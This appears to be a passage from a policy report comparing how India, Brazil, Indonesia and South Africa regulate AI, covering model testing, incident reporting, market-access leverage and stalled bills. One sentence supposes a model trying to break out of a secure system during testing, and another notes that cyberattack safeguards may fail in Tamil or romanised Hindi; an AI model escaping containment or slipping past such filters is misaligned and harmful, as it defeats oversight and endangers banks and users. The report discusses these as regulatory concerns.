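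The Constitution's guarantee of equality would help her only if she had the money to go to court and could wait for a ruling. A statute could give her cheaper protection. It might require an official to tell her which record the software had used, and give her a month to correct it, before stopping her rations. She could then show that her husband had never owned a car, without anyone needing to understand how the software worked.

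The government's closest proposal is Vaishnaw's plan to let only approved companies bid for official AI projects. This would keep out some bad suppliers, but it would not have helped the widow if officials had bought the same software from an approved company and trusted it as much.

Courts can already correct some of the state's mistakes. On 2 July the Supreme Court set aside orders by two company law tribunals because the orders relied on fake precedents generated by AI. But most people who lose their rations can't take their case to the Supreme Court, as the parties to that case could.

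### What India could require of foreign developers

India could ask foreign developers to test their models, report incidents and meet conditions before selling to Indians. The government already has some ways to press for each of these, but all were designed for other purposes.

#### Testing

To test models, the government would need people who can judge the results and legal power over developers. The AI Safety Institute has no power to demand access to a model. By late July 2026 the safety part of the IndiaAI Mission was supporting 13 projects, up from eight, in areas such as bias, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. This research would be useful in a hospital or a welfare office, but only the risk assessment projects seem likely to help judge whether a model can hack a bank.

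The Reserve Bank could influence American AI developers through the banks it regulates, without any Indian official having to order those developers to act. Its draft guidance of June 2026 would extend its rules on model risk to AI that banks buy from other companies. Suppose a bank in Mumbai wants to use an American company's coding agent. If the final guidance required the bank to understand the agent's weaknesses, the bank would ask the developer for its test results, and a developer that refused might lose the sale.

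This route reaches only developers that want to sell to banks, and it covers only the product the bank is buying. It would not have given India any information about Mythos while Anthropic was keeping the model from the public.

#### Incident reports

CERT-In already receives incident reports in India, but its six-hour reporting duty covers attacks on computers. A developer in California that discovered during a test that its model had tried to break out of a secure system would probably not have to tell CERT-In, even if millions of Indians used an earlier version of the model.

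A law could extend the reporting duty to dangerous behaviour that a developer finds in any model it offers in India. The law would have to define an incident carefully, because otherwise a company could report nothing or report every odd answer its chatbot gave. CERT-In would also need staff who could tell which reports mattered.

Enforcement would be harder abroad. Krishnan said in July that India had a registration system for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and can reach blocked sites, but that many providers "do not register in India and offer services from elsewhere". A small AI company with no Indian office could do the same. Avoiding registration would be much more awkward for Google and Microsoft, which have promised to spend billions of dollars in India.

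#### Conditions on market access

The government has the most leverage over companies that already have a large business in India. In summer 2026 WhatsApp announced a username feature, which MeitY feared criminals would use to impersonate others. The ministry gave WhatsApp three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under section 79 of the IT Act, and asked it to postpone the Indian launch until the ministry had finished consulting. IAPP noted that the episode had raised questions about whether MeitY was using safe harbour to approve products before launch, a power no statute gives it.

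The method resembles the permission demand of March 2024, but this time MeitY applied it to one feature with a specific danger. Such a letter might worry an AI developer less, because a stand-alone chatbot probably has no safe harbour to lose. MeitY's draft rule on obeying its advisories would have the same weakness, since it also works through safe harbour. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) gives 7 May as the deadline for comments on the draft.

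The government can also put pressure on a company through app stores. After videos showed people using an app to switch off battery-powered rickshaws remotely, it asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps. It could ask them to remove a chatbot too, but people could still use the model through websites and other companies' products. If the government then blocked the website, determined users could turn to the VPNs Krishnan was complaining about.

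The larger problem is that conditions on market access would not stop a criminal in another country from using a model against an Indian bank, because he could use it even if it were not sold in India. The conditions could only give India something to bargain with, such as permission to sell in return for test results.

Even that bargaining position depends on American policy. If Washington decides who may use the strongest models, Indian banks may have to ask for access to find their own vulnerabilities first. A threat to keep such a model out of India would then mostly worry the banks. IAPP thought recent developments over access to AI models had made Modi's message in Paris about making AI available to everyone more significant.

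Working with other governments looks more promising than acting alone. Krishnan said India had exchanged ideas on AI regulation with the European Union and with Pax Silica, an American-led initiative whose discussions cover AI infrastructure and access to computing power. In October Vaishnaw urged countries with leading AI industries to agree on common principles for evaluating the technology. India could accept safety tests done in London or Washington if it received the results. It would then need a few dozen specialists to read the results instead of hundreds to repeat the tests.

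India could also contribute to such tests. A filter that stops a model from helping with a cyberattack in English may fail when the request is in Tamil or in Hindi typed in Latin letters, and foreign testers may not know how India's payment systems work. If Indian researchers could show that a safeguard failed in this way, a developer would have a reason to work with them before releasing a model, even if no law required it.

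## Whether Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have followed a similar path

Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are also large developing democracies without a general AI law, but none is known to have changed its position as often as India. Brazil's Senate passed a comprehensive AI bill in December 2024, and the bill was still in the lower house in November 2026. Indonesia's government spent much of 2026 preparing rules it could issue without a vote in parliament. South Africa published a draft AI policy and withdrew it 16 days later because some of its sources did not exist.

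### Brazil's bill and its risk tiers

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill, PL 2338/2023. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists the older proposals that senators considered alongside it. One was a 2020 bill from the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. Going by its title, that bill set out foundations, principles and guidelines for AI, much as NITI Aayog's papers did in India.

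Pacheco's bill is more demanding. It sorts AI systems by their effect on people's lives and fundamental rights and sets rules for each level of risk, according to Brasil de Fato (2024), a news site. Vilela, a columnist, counts four levels: excessive, high, medium and low. The bill would ban systems with excessive risk, including weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention and software that predicts crimes. Police in São Paulo could therefore not buy software meant to predict who will commit a burglary, though they could presumably still use AI to transcribe interviews.

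The lawyers' institute IAB, which studied the July 2024 version of the bill, mentions only the excessive and high risk levels. The two counts of risk levels are probably compatible, since a law of this kind contains few rules for systems classed as harmless. IAB found the bill extremely complex. It wanted the law to regulate how people use AI and to avoid technical standards that would soon be obsolete, a position similar to that of India's Guidelines committee.

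### Who had a chance to soften it

The Brazilian Senate committee planned to vote on the AI bill in July 2024, but its chair, Carlos Viana, postponed it. On 28 November Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the bill, presented a new version. He said it balanced fundamental rights with the conditions for developing technology, Brasil de Fato reported.

Companies had good opportunities to ask for changes in between. In September Senator Marcos Pontes requested a hearing with the software association ABES, the industry body Conselho Digital and the founder of an AI start-up (Senado Federal, 2024). All three are on the Brazilian Senate's guest list for a hearing on how to classify risk, the part of the bill that mattered most to them because it decides which companies face the heaviest duties.

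The guest list is evidence that these groups had access, but it doesn't establish their influence because it doesn't show which of the nearly 200 amendments came from them or which ones Gomes accepted. The parties agreed on a text and the committee passed it by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December.

### Two years in the Chamber

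The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A special committee planned to hold hearings, write a report and then vote (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). It finished the hearings on schedule. The digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 between May and September.

The report took much longer. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished it. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that Motta also cited a procedural block on the Chamber's agenda and the need for a deal with the Senate. Any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate, so Motta had reason to settle them in advance.

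By July, Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections. Meanwhile, companies had to comply with strict AI rules from Brazil's electoral court, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Like the Reserve Bank of India when it instructed banks, the court did not have to wait for an AI law.

Brazil also lacks an AI regulator. The government has proposed a companion bill to create a national system for AI regulation and governance (SIA). An opinion article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) warned that the main bill, unless amended, might undermine the legal certainty it was meant to give businesses.

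The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when Caldero noted in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) that it would make AI developers pay copyright holders. In June the Chamber's science committee approved a separate, narrower bill on the rights of AI consumers, which includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

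In early December the Chamber passed a competition bill under which five American technology giants, including Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet, could face antitrust rules of their own (The Rio Times, *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, 2026). It did so despite growing trade pressure from the United States, which Mann had described days earlier in *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026). The largest technology companies evidently can't block every Brazilian law that affects them. But the competition bill targets a few very large companies, whereas the AI bill could also burden Brazilian banks, hospitals and start-ups, which have their own allies in Congress.

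### Indonesia's unfinished regulations

Indonesia already had a national AI strategy and a ministerial circular on AI ethics. A circular is roughly comparable to an Indian advisory.

On 11 June 2026, a day after Indian media quoted Vaishnaw's call for a new law, Indonesia's communication and digital affairs minister, Meutya Hafid, said the country urgently needed specific AI rules, according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). The government was working on two main texts, a national AI roadmap and rules on AI ethics. CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026) says the government planned to use a *perpres*, or presidential regulation. A presidential regulation is binding but ranks below a statute, and the president can issue one without parliament.

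The roadmap covers 2026 to 2029. According to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026), Meutya's deputy, Nezar Patria, said the government had kept the period short because a ten-year policy would be too slow to adapt to AI. The government was still preparing both the roadmap and the regulation on 19 October, when most of the roadmap's first year had passed.

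Meutya's explanation that day was partly about capacity. She said Indonesia should choose a pace that suited its workforce and resources, and that "our pace should not be set by other countries or tech companies" (Antara News' *Indonesia must determine its own AI development pace* (2026)). That reasoning could justify either strict rules or a long delay in introducing them.

In November the ministry said it was preparing rules in response to the danger of attacks by AI agents and working with the national cyber agency, according to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026). The creative economy ministry had been drafting AI guidelines for its own industries since at least July, according to Antara News' *Indonesia drafts AI guidelines for creative economy sectors* (2026).

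*Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future*, a 2026 Jakarta Post editorial, argues that AI is too important to be governed by executive orders and decrees alone. Pattanaik made a similar complaint about India. Indonesia's regulation would be harder to drop than an advisory, but a future president could still replace it without parliament's approval.

### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in spring 2026. The government published it on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to comment.

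Then the news site News24 found that several academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed this and withdrew the draft, saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's integrity and credibility (SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026)). ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) describes the references as AI hallucinations, false information that a chatbot presents as real.

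South Africa's formal withdrawal of the policy took longer. The cabinet approved it in June, and the official gazette notice is dated 12 June, two days after the deadline for comments. The comment period therefore formally ran for its full two months, although the minister had already abandoned the policy.

The episode resembles India's two-week demand for permission to release AI models, but it had a different cause. MeitY dropped a requirement that companies had attacked, whereas Malatsi withdrew a document because of its bibliography, without rejecting its proposals. The cabinet wanted a new version that would still set national standards for the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). South Africa therefore did not reverse its position on binding rules.

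The failure to check the references reflects poor supervision more than a shortage of specialists. "We didn't interrogate the bibliography," Malatsi said (Whitehead, 2026). A careful junior official could have looked up the references, since this takes time and patience but not rare expertise in AI.

The replacement should reach the cabinet by March 2027, months after the government had promised it, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. The public won't see it until the cabinet approves it for comment. In November 2026 the officials responsible told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief MPs on it, while MPs considered whether the country needed a dedicated AI Act (Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). Outsiders found the false references last time, so keeping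 the new draft secret means any serious mistakes may again come to light only after the cabinet has approved it.

### The four countries side by side

In the table, "unclear" means that the evidence is too thin for a yes or a no.

| | India | Brazil | Indonesia | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding AI law | No general law, but binding rules on labels | No general law, but binding electoral rules; bill in the Chamber | No general law; presidential regulation in preparation | No; MPs are considering one |
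| Lead regulator | MeitY, with sectoral regulators | None yet; a bill would create the SIA | No AI regulator yet; the communication and digital ministry leads on policy | No AI regulator yet; the communications department leads on policy |
| Public testing body | AI Safety Institute, with no power to demand models | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access to frontier models for testing | No public evidence of any | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
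| Publicly funded computing | Subsidised rental, with over 38,000 chips on offer | Unclear | Planned, but it is unclear who will pay | Unclear |
| Major reversals | 2023, March 2024, 2025 and 2026 | None known; repeated delays | None known; delays | Draft policy withdrawn in 2026, with no change of position |

As far as is known, India has done more than Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa to prepare for testing AI. Republika's *Wamenkomdigi* (2026) reports that Indonesia wants its own AI models and computing infrastructure.

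### Which explanations travel

Elections affected the timing of AI rules in both Brazil and India. Brazil's Congress left its AI bill until after the 2026 vote, and in February 2024 an Indian minister had planned to leave new deepfake rules until after that year's election. Yet officials in both countries acted on the use of AI in campaigns before polling day. An approaching election seems to delay general laws and hasten narrow rules about the election itself. In Brazil, though, an unfinished report and the lack of a deal with the Senate might have delayed the vote on the bill anyway.

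New AI capabilities help explain policy in India and Indonesia, where officials responded to the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks. But Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill more than a year before Claude Mythos alarmed Indian banks. Lawmakers may need such a shock only if they had previously held that existing law was enough.

Limited capacity explains Indonesia's pace better than South Africa's or Brazil's, since Indonesia's minister said the pace should depend on the country's people and resources. It may have contributed to the delays in South Africa. It explains much less in Brazil, where Congress had a detailed text and held a dozen hearings, and the main obstacle was a lack of political agreement.

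Governments commonly want investment, but this does little to predict whether they will favor regulating AI. Indonesia's ministry presented AI regulation as a way to increase productive use of the technology, according to Antara News' *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (2026), so officials can cite growth as a reason for rules as well as against them. Companies had access to lawmakers in Brazil and India, but only in India is there a clear case of the government dropping a demand soon after companies protested. There is no good evidence that companies caused the delays in Indonesia or South Africa.

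India has probably reversed its policy repeatedly in part because the government relies on letters and speeches to set it. A Brazilian minister could not cancel the Senate's bill with a letter or speech, and the slow pace of Congress protects the bill as well as delaying it. The anger over Gemini's answer about Modi also has no known parallel in Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa.

Four countries are too few to settle these questions, particularly with five explanations to test. The cases also aren't independent, because all four governments deal with the same American companies and read the same news about AI. The evidence covers eight years in India but mostly 2026 in Indonesia and South Africa, so a longer history of either might reveal reversals like India's. None of the four has passed a general AI law, so comparing them can't show what it takes to pass one, though it can show what delays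 it.
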